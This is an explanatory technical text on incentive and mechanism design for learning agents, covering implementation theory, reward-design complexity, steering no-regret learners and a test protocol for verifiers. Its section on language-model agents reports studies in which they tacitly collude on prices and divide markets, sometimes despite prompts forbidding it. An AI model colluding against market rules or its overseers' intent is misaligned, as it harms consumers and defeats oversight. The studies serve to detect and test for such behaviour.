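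A scheme *weakly implements* an objective if at least one of its equilibria meets the objective. It *strongly implements* the objective if it has an equilibrium and every equilibrium meets the objective. Without the requirement that an equilibrium exist, a scheme with none would qualify automatically. The checking bonus implements mutual checking weakly but not strongly.

Strong implementation is harder when the agents know something about their own preferences that the designer does not. The economist Eric Maskin found the main limit in a paper that he circulated in 1977 and published in 1999. Let F(R) be the set of acceptable outcomes when the agents have preferences R, and write x R_i y if agent i likes x at least as much as y. The rule F satisfies *Maskin monotonicity* if

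$$x\in F(R)\ \text{ and }\ \big(x\,R_i\,y\Rightarrow x\,R'_i\,y\ \text{ for all } i,y\big)\quad\text{imply}\quad x\in F(R').$$

In other words, if x is acceptable under R and no outcome overtakes x in anyone's ranking when preferences change to R′, x must stay acceptable. Every rule that a mechanism can strongly implement in Nash equilibrium has this property. Suppose an equilibrium under R produces x. No agent could have reached a better outcome by deviating alone, and this remains true under R′. The same behaviour is therefore an equilibrium under R′ and still produces x, so x must be acceptable under R′ too.

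The condition rules out some reasonable goals. Suppose the two agents can tell which files are risky, but the designer can't, and the designer wants them to check only the risky ones. If the agents care only about effort and pay, their preferences are the same for every file. Any equilibrium for risky files is then also an equilibrium for safe ones, so no scheme based on the agents' actions and reports can strongly implement the goal. The bonus of 4 weakly implements it, because neither agent gains by deviating when both check the risky files and skip the safe ones. A designer with this goal therefore has to rely on a scheme with several equilibria.

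With three or more agents, monotonicity is sufficient as long as an outcome is acceptable whenever all agents but one rank it first. The mechanism in the standard proof settles some disagreements by letting whoever names the largest whole number choose the outcome. There is no largest whole number, so this contest has no equilibrium unless the agents already agree on the outcome. The theorem does not describe what agents would do if they ended up in the contest.

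### How hard it is to find rewards that work

If the designer knows every payoff, monotonicity holds automatically, and the remaining question is whether suitable rewards exist within the budget. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) studies this question for games that go on forever. The agents act simultaneously, and their combined actions determine the next state. Each agent receives a payoff in every state and maximizes its long-run average payoff. The designer can add rewards for particular agents in particular states.

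In one example, two robots shuttle between opposite corners of a small grid. Each trip passes through one of two middle squares, and both routes give a robot an average payoff of 1/2. Every combination of routes is an equilibrium, including those in which the robots keep meeting in the same square. The designer adds a reward of 1 to two of the first robot's moves on one route, which raises that route's average payoff to 1. The designer does the same for the second robot on the other route. After this change, the robots use different routes in every equilibrium, except possibly during an initial period.

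Gutierrez and colleagues state the designer's goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express requirements on endless sequences of events, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". They also consider GR(1), a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening". How hard it is to decide whether a suitable reward scheme exists within the budget depends on the language and the type of implementation.

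| | Goal in LTL | Goal in GR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak implementation | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Strong implementation | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, though the known methods for the hardest of them can take exponential time. For LTL goals, strong implementation does not increase this difficulty, because testing an LTL formula on a single system is already PSPACE-complete, even when the agents have no incentives.

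For GR(1) goals, strong implementation is one level harder than weak implementation. A designer can prove weak implementation by submitting a reward scheme and one good equilibrium, which a verifier can check quickly. Strong implementation requires a scheme under which *every* equilibrium is good, so the verifier also has to rule out bad equilibria. A critic can refute the claim for the submitted scheme by exhibiting one bad equilibrium, but no comparably short way to confirm it is known in general. A verifier should therefore expect a structural argument from a designer who claims strong implementation, or plan for an exhaustive search.

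A path of play can occur in equilibrium exactly when each agent earns at least as much as it could get by deviating and then being punished by all the others. The procedure guesses these punishment levels, then looks for paths on which every agent earns at least its level. The printed version for strong implementation appears to miss some bad equilibria because it searches at only one guessed set of levels. Suppose the agents' first choice between Check and Skip fixes their payoffs forever. If the guessed level is 3 for each agent, the procedure finds mutual checking but misses mutual skipping, which earns each agent only 1. A verifier should repeat the search for every possible set of levels, which leaves the complexity classes unchanged.

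### Payments that depend on history

A designer can often do more by basing payments on past behaviour. *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design* (Najib and Perelli, 2024) uses *reward machines*, small programs with finitely many internal states that track the course of play and use it to decide each payment.

In their example, a robot can carry goods from a location t to a location m through one of two corridors, l and r. The designer gains 2 when the robot reaches m and 1 when it uses corridor l. The robot has no preferences, so in the worst equilibrium it moves between t and r forever and the designer gets nothing. A fixed reward for reaching m would reward both routes. A reward machine can give a reward of 1 only when the robot reaches m from l, and in every equilibrium the robot then eventually repeats the cycle t, l, m. After subtracting the reward, the designer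 earns (0 + 1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 2/3 per step.

Paying only for every second delivery raises the designer's payoff to 5/6, since the robot still earns most by delivering. Paying for every k-th delivery gives the designer 1 − 1/(3k), which increases with k, so no finite machine is the best. This result assumes that the robot cares only about its average reward over an infinite future. A robot that discounts later rewards, or trains on short episodes, might never respond to a payment that comes once in a thousand deliveries.

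Najib and Perelli define two design problems. In weak improvement, the designer wants to raise the value of the best equilibrium by more than a given amount. In strong improvement, the designer wants to do the same for the worst equilibrium. They state that a computer could solve approximate versions of both problems in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP problems. Their procedure as printed does not establish this for strong improvement, because it takes the minimum over reward machines as well as over equilibria. These machines include one that never gives a reward, so the procedure would report no improvement for the delivery robot, even though their own machine raises the value of the worst equilibrium from 0 to 2/3.

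Both this work and that of Gutierrez and colleagues consider only deterministic strategies, so their guarantees don't cover equilibria in which agents randomize. In one of Najib and Perelli's proofs, whenever the system reaches a bad state, the rewards make two agents play *matching pennies*, in which one agent wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. No pair of deterministic choices is an equilibrium, so the analysis rules out the bad state. But if both agents choose at random with equal odds, neither can gain by deviating, and the system stays in the bad state. A verifier should reject a claim of strong implementation that relies on this trick unless the agents cannot randomize.

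### Repairing the bonus

The designer can remove both bad equilibria under the checking bonus by also promising 2.1 to an agent that checks while its partner skips. Checking alone then earns −1 + 2.1 = 1.1.

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 3, 3 | 1.1, 1 |
| **A skips** | 1, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Check now earns each agent more than Skip whatever the partner does, so it is *strictly* dominant, and mutual checking is the only equilibrium. The new promise costs nothing, because neither agent checks alone.

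This is an instance of k-implementation, in which an outside party can influence a game only by promising payments. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the party can secure a combination of actions at no cost exactly when that combination is already an equilibrium. The party promises each agent enough to make its intended action worthwhile even if the others don't cooperate, and if they all cooperate, it pays nothing. This works only if the agents trust the promises. When agents have private types, securing an outcome at no cost is impossible in general.

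The original bonus still costs 8 whenever both agents check. Without it, each agent would gain 2 by skipping while its partner checks, so the cost formula gives a minimum of 4. The designer can reach this minimum by paying each agent 2 when both check and 2.1 to an agent that checks alone. But an agent whose partner checks then earns 1 whether it checks or skips, so one agent checking while the other skips is also an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz avoid this problem by assuming that agents never use a weakly dominated action. To avoid relying on that assumption, the designer must make checking strictly better whether or not the partner checks, for instance by paying 2.1 for every check. This costs 4.2 when both agents check, about half as much as the original bonus.

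The flat payment is also safer when agents interact repeatedly and remember past rounds. Under the repaired bonus, the agents could alternate between both checking and both skipping, earning 2 per round on average, with each threatening to skip forever if the other breaks the pattern. An agent that broke it could then earn at most 1.1 per round, so the threat deters both from deviating. The agents therefore skip half the time in equilibrium, even though Check is dominant in any single round. Under the flat payment, an agent earns 1.1 by checking and 1 by skipping whatever its partner does, so threats have no effect.

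A designer can also promise too much for outcomes that should never occur. If an agent that checks alone received 8 instead of 2.1, the two agents could take turns checking alone. Each would earn 7 and 1 in alternate rounds, averaging 4, which is more than the 3 each earns when both check. The designer would pay the same amount for half as many checks.

The problem becomes harder when the designer accepts several outcomes, such as any outcome in which at least one agent checks. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that finding the smallest payment that confines agents to a chosen set of outcomes is NP-hard. *Game Implementation* (2022) conjectures that the problem is also in NP but reports that no published proof is known.

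### Installing a unique equilibrium with few reward levels

Real rewards often come from a short list, such as letter grades or whole numbers of points. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer who can replace any payoff in a game, but only with values from a finite set Ω. The designer wants to make a chosen combination of actions the unique equilibrium with as little total change to the payoffs as possible. The paper assumes that every agent has at least two actions.

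In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the designer can make any chosen combination a strict equilibrium if and only if Ω contains at least three values. Let R be the first player's payoff and (a, b) the chosen actions. For every alternative a′ and b′, a strict equilibrium requires

$$R(a',b)\ <\ R(a,b)\ <\ R(a,b'),$$

which takes three different values. Three are also enough, because the designer can put the lowest value wherever only the first player deviates, the highest wherever only the second does, and the middle value everywhere else. In a zero-sum game, a strict equilibrium of this kind is also the only Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium.

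In general-sum games with any number of players, two reward values are necessary and sufficient to make the chosen actions strictly dominant. The designer gives each agent the higher value if it takes its chosen action and the lower value otherwise. The flat payment for checking has the same form, since each agent's reward depends only on its own action. Strict dominance again rules out every other equilibrium of all three kinds.

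A finite list of values also ensures that a cheapest solution exists. Suppose the payment for each check must exceed 2. If it can be any real number, there is no smallest sufficient payment, because 2.1 can be lowered to 2.01, then to 2.001, and so on. If payments come in steps of 0.1, the smallest is 2.1. Han and colleagues use this to find optimal changes without a general-purpose solver. They tested the zero-sum algorithm on random games with six actions per player and ten reward levels. In every trial, the chosen actions were the only Nash equilibrium, and the cost matched that of a separate integer program to within 10⁻⁷.

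Requiring dominance can lead the designer to change the rewards more than necessary, because a game can have a unique equilibrium without a strictly dominant action for every player. Han and colleagues add up the changes to every cell of the payoff table, including cells that the agents never reach, whereas Monderer and Tennenholtz's k-implementation counts only payments that the designer might have to make. A verifier should know which of the two totals a designer has minimized. Han and colleagues also point out that an attacker with access to the rewards could use the same algorithms to install an equilibrium of its own, so a verifier should compare the rewards in use with the approved ones.

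### Assuming which equilibrium the agents will play

A designer can also leave several equilibria in place and assume that the agents will play a particular one. In Deep Incentive Design, Thoma and colleagues assume that agents play the correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy.

The system joins two neural networks. The first, the *mechanism generator*, takes a description of the situation ω and produces an adjusted game G. The second, which Thoma and colleagues train beforehand and then freeze, takes G and predicts its maximum-entropy equilibrium σ*. Training adjusts the generator's weights θ by following the gradient of the designer's loss L through both networks:

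$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\sigma^*}\,\frac{d\sigma^*}{dG}\,\frac{dG}{d\theta}.$$

The middle factor, dσ*/dG, measures how the equilibrium shifts when the payoffs change. This derivative exists for almost all games if the constraints allow each agent to gain a small amount by deviating, which Thoma and colleagues set to 0.01. One trained generator handles two-player games with 2 to 16 actions per player.

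Thoma and colleagues tested the system on three tasks. In contract design, a principal pays two agents based on an outcome, without seeing what they did. In scheduling, the designer taxes agents that choose machines for their jobs, to reduce the time until the last machine finishes. In the third task, the designer constructs a game whose equilibrium matches a given pattern of play. The researchers scored each scheme at the equilibrium that the second network predicted and again at the one that an exact solver found. The percentages below are the share of games in which the scheme did no harm.

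| Measure | Equilibrium | Predicted | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in principal's payoff (higher is better) | Correlated | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) |
| Change in finishing time (lower is better) | Correlated | −0.339 (88%) | −0.096 (57%) |
| | Coarse correlated | −0.211 (99%) | −0.050 (84%) |
| Distance from target pattern (lower is better) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
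| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |

The schemes helped on average, but much less than the network predicted. With correlated equilibrium, the contracts left the principal worse off in nearly half of the games. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator may exploit errors in the network that predicts equilibria. Further local search with the exact solver found better schemes nearby, raising the average gain from contracts to 0.29 for correlated equilibrium and 0.52 for coarse correlated equilibrium.

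Thoma and colleagues calculate even the exact scores by assuming that the agents play the maximum-entropy equilibrium, and they do not test the schemes at any other. They argue that this choice makes the schemes more robust, because the principal's payoff is highest at a corner of the set of equilibria, while the maximum-entropy equilibrium lies towards the middle. Choosing it avoids the most optimistic forecast, but doesn't limit how bad the other equilibria can be.

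### What optimism and caution cost

The checking example is small enough to compare these assumptions exactly. The last three columns show how often both agents check under the best, the maximum-entropy and the worst correlated equilibrium.

| Payments | Total paid when both check | Best | Maximum entropy | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 each if both check | 4.2 | 100% | 54% | 0% |
| 4 each if both check | 8 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
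| 10 each if both check | 20 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 each if both check, 2.1 for checking alone | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.1 for every check | 4.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An optimistic designer would consider all five schemes equally effective and choose one of the two that cost 4.2, with no reason to prefer the one that works. The maximum-entropy rule distinguishes schemes with one equilibrium from schemes with several, because it spreads probability over whatever the constraints allow. But among the first three schemes, it ranks highest the one with the smallest bonus, under which an agent needs to be 95% sure of its partner before checking is worthwhile. Because the agents gain so little from checking, a correlated equilibrium can contain few rounds in which only one of them checks, and the rule puts most of the probability on the two outcomes in which they do the same thing. The figure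 of 54% reflects the shape of the set of equilibria and is not a prediction of how any particular agents will behave.

For a game with a written-out payoff table, a verifier can compute the worst case directly. Let V(a) be the designer's value for the joint action a, u_i agent i's payoff under the scheme, and σ(a) the probability of a. The worst correlated equilibrium solves the linear program

$$\begin{aligned}
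\min_{\sigma}\quad & \sum_a \sigma(a)\,V(a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\le 0\quad\text{for all } i,\,a_i,\,a_i',
\end{aligned}$$

where the probabilities σ(a) are non-negative and sum to one. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the result is a proven lower bound for all Nash equilibria too, including mixed ones. It can be too pessimistic if the agents have no means of coordinating. The largest games in the Deep Incentive Design experiments have 16 actions per player, which gives 256 unknowns and 480 incentive constraints, a small problem for any standard solver. A designer who selects schemes by maximum entropy could therefore report the worst case alongside the prediction at little extra cost.

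If the designer can't remove a bad equilibrium, it may still be able to limit how much it lowers payoffs. The *price of anarchy* compares the agents' total payoff in the worst equilibrium with the highest possible total. Garrido-Merchán considers one theorem bounding it the most immediately useful result in the monograph, because it guarantees a level of welfare for agents known only to reach some coarse correlated equilibrium. With the bonus of 4, the agents earn a total of 2 when both skip and 6 when both check, so the worst equilibrium achieves a third of the maximum. But these bounds concern the agents' payoffs, and a designer who wants the work checked gains nothing when both skip.

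Planning for the worst equilibrium can require larger payments, a harder computation, or giving up a goal such as checking only the risky files. The designer can avoid these drawbacks if it has good evidence that the agents will play the intended equilibrium, for example because it trains them and can observe which equilibrium they reach. If other people supply the agents or replace them later, that evidence may no longer apply, and it is safer to decide whether to approve the scheme based on its worst equilibrium.

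## Testing whether learning agents reach the intended equilibrium

A designer who trains the agents can observe the outcome they reach. But each run shows the outcome for only one learning algorithm and one starting point, and changing either can lead the agents to a different equilibrium under the same incentive scheme. A verifier can use theory to decide which changes are worth testing.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

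After T rounds, agent i's regret is the difference between what its best fixed action would have earned and what the agent did earn:

$$R_i(T)=\max_{a_i'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a^t)\big].$$

A no-regret learner's average regret, R_i(T)/T, approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows. Many standard algorithms keep R_i(T) on the order of √T, so average regret falls by a factor of ten when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

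A verifier can count how often each combination of actions occurs. An agent's average regret is the amount by which these frequencies violate that agent's condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. If no agent has regret in the long run, the frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. They may not settle on a single equilibrium, and some equilibria in the set can be bad for the designer.

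*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example of a first-price auction in which two bidders each value the item at 1. In each round, both bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal probability. If they split the wins evenly, each earns about 0.271 per round. No fixed bid would earn more than 0.27, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The seller collects 0.46 on average, although competition should push the price close to 1. For every coarse correlated equilibrium, some no-regret algorithms converge to it, because the agents can follow an agreed schedule of bids and switch to ordinary learning if anyone departs from it. A verifier who knows only that the agents have no regret therefore can't rule out this outcome.

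### Starting points in the checking game

With the bonus of 4 for mutual checking, the starting point decides the result. Let x and y be the probabilities that agents A and B check. In the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of gradual learning, each probability changes in proportion to the current advantage of checking over skipping:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(4y-2),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=y(1-y)(4x-2).$$

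Agents that start on the line x + y = 1 stay on it, because the two rates cancel there. The line divides the square of possible starting points in half. Agents learn to check if they start above the line and to skip if they start below it. If A starts by checking 70% of the time and B 20%, both end up skipping.

For other bonuses, the boundary is a curve. About 99% of starting points lead to mutual skipping when the bonus is 2.1, compared with about 11% when it is 10. The maximum-entropy rule ranked the bonus of 2.1 highest of these three, but it is by far the worst for these learners.

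The repaired scheme, which adds 2.1 for checking alone, removes the problem. The advantage of checking becomes 0.1 + 1.9y, which is always positive, so the agents learn to check together from any starting point where both sometimes check. Learning can still be slow, because the advantage is close to 0.1 while the partner mostly skips. Suppose the agents use *multiplicative weights*, which multiplies the weight on each action by exp(η × payoff) after every round and picks actions in proportion to their weights. For small η this closely follows the replicator dynamics, with 1/η rounds per unit of time. If η is 0.01 and both agents start by checking 1% of the time, they need about 2,150 rounds to reach 99%.

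The flat payment of 2.1 for every check is slower still, because its margin is always 0.1. It takes about 9,200 rounds. After 1,000 rounds the agents still check less than 3% of the time, so a short test would wrongly reject the scheme. A flat payment of 3 would take about 920 rounds but cost 6 per round instead of 4.2 once both agents check.

### Steering learners with small payments

A designer can also adjust payments during learning to lead agents to a chosen equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2023) studies a mediator who watches the agents and can only add non-negative payments. The mediator knows the agents' payoffs, which are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a bound on their regret, but not how they learn.

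Suppose the target is an equilibrium in which no agent randomizes, in a game where all agents move once, at the same time. The mediator promises to pay each agent that plays its target action a small amount α if all the others play theirs, and 1 + α otherwise. As in k-implementation, the target action is then each agent's best choice whatever the others do, and here it beats every alternative by at least α.

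Each round in which an agent departs from its target action therefore adds at least α to its regret, so the share of such rounds is at most R(T)/(αT). A smaller α lowers the payments but weakens this bound. If regret grows as √T, the best compromise is to shrink α at the rate T^(−1/4). The average payment and the distance from the target then shrink at this rate too, so reducing both tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

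This argument also gives a check on the repaired bonus. Under that bonus, every skip adds at least 0.1 to an agent's regret, so an agent whose recorded regret averages 0.01 per round skipped in at most 10% of rounds.

What steering can achieve depends on the budget and on what the mediator sees.

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| The total budget stays fixed, however long the agents play | Impossible in some games |
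| One simultaneous move, or the mediator sees complete strategies | Possible, with average payments of order T^(−1/4) |
| Many steps, the mediator sees only the moves made, and payments per round have a fixed cap | Impossible in some games |
| The same, but the cap may grow with T | Possible, with average payments of order T^(−1/8) |
| The target requires randomization, and the mediator cannot advise agents | Impossible in some games |
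| The mediator can recommend actions privately | Possible even for many correlated targets |

A fixed budget fails because agents can stay in a bad equilibrium except in the rounds when they are paid to leave it. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two agents keep choosing A although the mediator wants B. To make A unprofitable for a round, the mediator has to offer payments that the agents can collect by changing their behaviour for that round. A budget of M can pay for at most 2M such rounds, after which the agents return to A for good.

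In games with many steps, the difficulty is getting an agent to leave the bad equilibrium without also paying it in the good one. The moves that distinguish the two equilibria may occur so rarely that only a very large payment for them would affect the agent's behavior.

### When the designer doesn't know the payoffs

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a designer can learn agents' payoffs by paying them. With a single agent, the designer lowers the payment for whichever action the agent currently chooses and raises the payments for the other actions. Over time, the average payments offset the agent's preferences. Without any bonus, skipping is worth 2 more than checking, so the designer would end up paying 2 more for a check. If effort were worse than assumed and made checking worth −4, the difference in payments would settle at 5, revealing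 the error.

With several agents, the designer also sends signals. It pays all but one of them to hold a fixed combination of actions while it studies the remaining agent, then repeats this for every agent and combination. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The designer can then steer the agents to the outcome with the highest value net of payments, with a shortfall of order T^(−1/4).

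That method covers games in which all players move once, at the same time. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends it to games with many steps, where the designer sees only what actually happened in each round. Over T rounds, the distance from the target still shrinks like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, but average payments shrink like T^(−1/8), so cutting them tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds.

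Both results assume that agents have no regret within each signal or context. In Yorulmaz and Başar's model, an agent keeps a separate learning state for each context and updates it only in rounds with that context. A language model that carries lessons from one prompt to the next may violate the no-regret assumption, so a designer who relies on either theorem should test whether it holds.

### Learners in truthful auctions

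Even a strategy-proof mechanism can miss its intended equilibrium when the agents learn. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated many rounds of a second-price auction between two multiplicative-weights agents whose owners value the item at 1 and 0.5. Honest bids would give a price of 0.5, but the average price settled at about 0.27. The first agent soon learned to bid above 0.5 and won every time. From then on, the second agent earned nothing from any bid up to 0.5, so its payoffs gave it no reason to prefer the honest bid.

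The low price gives owners a reason to mislead their own agents. An owner who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who values it at 0.5 always loses if it tells its agent the true value. If it tells the agent that the item is worth 1, the agent always wins at an average price of about 0.27, and the owner gains about 0.13 per round. The auction remains strategy-proof for a single sale, but the owners are playing a different game, in which they choose what to tell their agents.

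*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses this game more generally. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, each unit costs 1/2 to make, and the price is 1 minus total output. Agents told the true cost produce 1/6 each and earn 1/36 each. If one owner tells its agent that the cost is 3/8, that agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the owner's profit rises to 1/32. The other owner has the same incentive, and in the equilibrium between the owners, both claim a cost of 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each. Owners can even gain by misinforming an agent that has a dominant strategy, if doing so changes how the other agent learns to respond.

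The repaired checking bonus avoids this problem. Checking is dominant for both agents, so nothing A's owner tells its agent changes what B's agent learns. Under the original bonus, manipulation could even help the designer, because an owner who exaggerates the value of checking makes its agent check whatever its partner does, and the partner then learns to check too.

Owners also choose which agents to deploy, and a test that fixes the agents in advance would miss those choices. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) gives a bargaining example where both owners pick a cheap model and one adds a tool that improves its bargaining position. Each earns 3.90. With stronger models and no tool, they would earn 3.91 and 4.23, but each would have a reason to switch back.

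One remedy is to make honest bidding strictly better than every alternative. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding some randomness to the allocation, so that low bidders sometimes win and learn from the result. Bids then converge to the true values. The seller loses some revenue because the item sometimes goes to the wrong bidder. Compared with honest bidding in a second-price auction, the total loss over T rounds is about T^(3/4) with one fixed auction, or about √T if the seller starts with a randomized auction and switches to a second-price auction at a time fixed in advance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the losses over 10,000 rounds would be 1,000 and 100, respectively.

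Aggarwal and colleagues also show that convergence to honest bidding depends on the agents' relative learning speeds. In a deterministic truthful auction, the agent with the lower value never converges to honest bidding if the other agent learns at least as fast. In a second-price auction, it does converge if it learns strictly faster than the other agent. A test that gives every agent the same learning rate cannot detect this dependence.

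Changing the agents' learning algorithm can reverse which of two auctions is more competitive. Kolumbus and Nisan find that multiplicative-weights agents reach the competitive price in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. In work that Aggarwal and colleagues review, *Q-learning* agents, which estimate the long-run value of each action, collude in first-price auctions and learn honest bids in second-price ones. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reports that telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won makes first-price auctions more competitive. If agents can also pay each other, *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that the second-price auction is not stable for any regret-minimizing agents, and the seller's revenue can fall to zero.

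### Taking turns

Patient agents can also collude in the checking game by taking turns checking, as they could with a payment of 8 for checking alone. If that payment is s, each agent earns s − 1 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of s/2. When s is above 6, this is more than the 3 that each earns when both check.

The agent whose turn it is to skip could earn 3 immediately by checking. To deter this, the agents can threaten to end the arrangement and both check from then on. If each agent values a payoff in the next round at δ times a payoff now, the threat works when

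$$\frac{1+(s-1)\delta}{1-\delta^2}\ \ge\ \frac{3}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{2}{s-4}.$$

With s = 8, agents need a δ of only 0.5. With s = 6.1, they need about 0.95.

Tests with no-regret learners will never reveal this flaw. With s = 8, an agent that takes turns earns 4 per round, but it would earn 5 by always choosing Check against the same sequence of partner's actions. No-regret learning rules out this regret of 1 per round. Regret is calculated as if the partner's actions would stay the same, whereas a patient agent considers how the partner will respond. A designer who tests only with no-regret learners could therefore approve a scheme that fails with agents that plan ahead.

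### Collusion between language models

Language models can arrive at similar arrangements without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, kept written notes, and was told to maximize long-run profit. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices generally settled above the competitive level. Prices were markedly higher when the prompt repeated the profit goal than when it mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

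The researchers tested whether the agents' notes affected prices by resetting runs to an earlier period and replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 and extend to first-price auctions.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher market in which the cheaper firm gets all the customers. They first ran every pairing of seven conventional learning algorithms for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried less often, 20 ended near the competitive price. Only five of the seven pairings with UCB did, and prices stayed near the ceiling when both agents used it.

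Theory explains part of this pattern. An agent has no *swap regret* if it could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. The play of such agents approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which each firm earns at most the margin of one price step. Ordinary no-regret learners can also reach coarse correlated equilibria with high prices.

With language models in the same market, prices depended on the interface. Agents that saw the full price history and set one price each period kept prices high. When the model received summaries of past results and produced a probability distribution over prices every 25 or 50 periods, prices fell towards the competitive level. In a related market, Bichler and colleagues changed these features one at a time. Asking for a distribution instead of a single price left prices high, while hiding the rival's prices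 or summarizing the history lowered them the most. Each variant had only five runs and results varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Other experiments suggest further conditions to test:

- Agents in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) started from the belief that prices should be near the competitive level, and a small reasoning model still showed tacit collusion. Added noise did not reduce it.
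- *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that optimizing prompts for profit makes collusion more stable, and that the behaviour carries over to new markets.
- In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), differences between agents generally weaken collusion, but a difference in model size can strengthen it, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows.
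- *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models divided two product markets between them without communicating.

Evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude works. Agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* responded to a simple request to avoid collusion, but in another study, reviewed in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion and a ban in the prompt did not. Designers should therefore not rely on a prompt alone to prevent collusion.

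### Designers trained against simulated agents

Some designers learn by observing how simulated agents respond. The best-known example is the *AI Economist*, which sets income taxes in a simulated world. As Tacchetti and colleagues describe it, players gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each player learns to maximize the value of its after-tax income minus a penalty for its labour. The designer, also a learning agent, sets a tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally among the players. It tries to maximize the product of total income and a measure of income equality.

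Players with more building skill specialized in building, while the others sold them materials. The designer learned taxes similar to those recommended by an established economic theory, which derives optimal rates from the distribution of income and how strongly people respond to taxes. This agreement is reassuring, but it mainly shows that the designer solved the simulated problem. The same taxes could have other effects if real people hide income or value leisure differently from the simulated players.

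*Democratic AI* addressed this gap by using data from people. In an investment game, players with unequal starting funds decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and a mechanism divided the proceeds among them. The developers trained a neural network to choose a division that would win players' votes, using simulated players modelled on human behaviour. When they tested the network's mechanism on people, it won the popular vote against human-designed alternatives. This result is much stronger evidence of transfer than success in the simulation. However, the test covered only one kind of game, and a majority can approve of a mechanism that treats a minority badly.

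Language models now design the rewards in systems such as Urgun's GARDEN. GARDEN's results in unseen battles show that a reward can transfer to new scenarios when agents train on it there from scratch. A separate test is needed to find out whether the reward would also work for agents that use a different learning algorithm or already have habits of their own.

An agent that does well against one opponent can do badly against another. In one of Bichler and colleagues' illustrative runs, a language model earned 63% of the profits against Exp3, an algorithm that learns slowly. The same kind of agent earned only 29% against a faster algorithm that used the rival's prices.

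### A test protocol

The checking game shows how much the choice of test agents can matter. The middle columns of the table below are for learners without memory, with the learning rate of 0.01 used above. The last column gives the lowest rate of mutual checking that sufficiently patient agents with memory can sustain in equilibrium.

| Payments | Starting points that lead to mutual checking | Rounds to go from 1% to 99% checking | Lowest rate with patient agents |
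|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 each if both check | 1% | Never | 0% |
| 4 each if both check | 50% | Never | 0% |
| 10 each if both check | 89% | Never | 0% |
| 4 each if both check, 2.1 for checking alone | 100% | 2,150 | About 3% |
| 4 each if both check, 8 for checking alone | 100% | 270 | 0% |
| 2.1 for every check | 100% | 9,200 | 100% |

A designer who tested only simple learners would choose the scheme that pays 8 for checking alone, because it works from every starting point and is the fastest. But patient agents can defeat it by taking turns. The flat payment is the slowest, but it is the only one of the six schemes that works for every kind of agent in the table.

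A verifier should therefore vary at least the following conditions:

1. Start agents from many different behaviours, including the worst known equilibrium. With the bonus of 10, a single random start has an 89% chance of success, and even 20 random starts have about a one in ten chance of missing the bad outcome.
2. Use several learning algorithms with different learning rates, and run them long enough to settle. In Bichler and colleagues' markets, pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own profits or rewards needed a median of 600,000 periods to reach the competitive region.
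3. Include agents that remember past rounds and plan ahead. For language models, vary the prompt, the history they see and whether they can keep notes.
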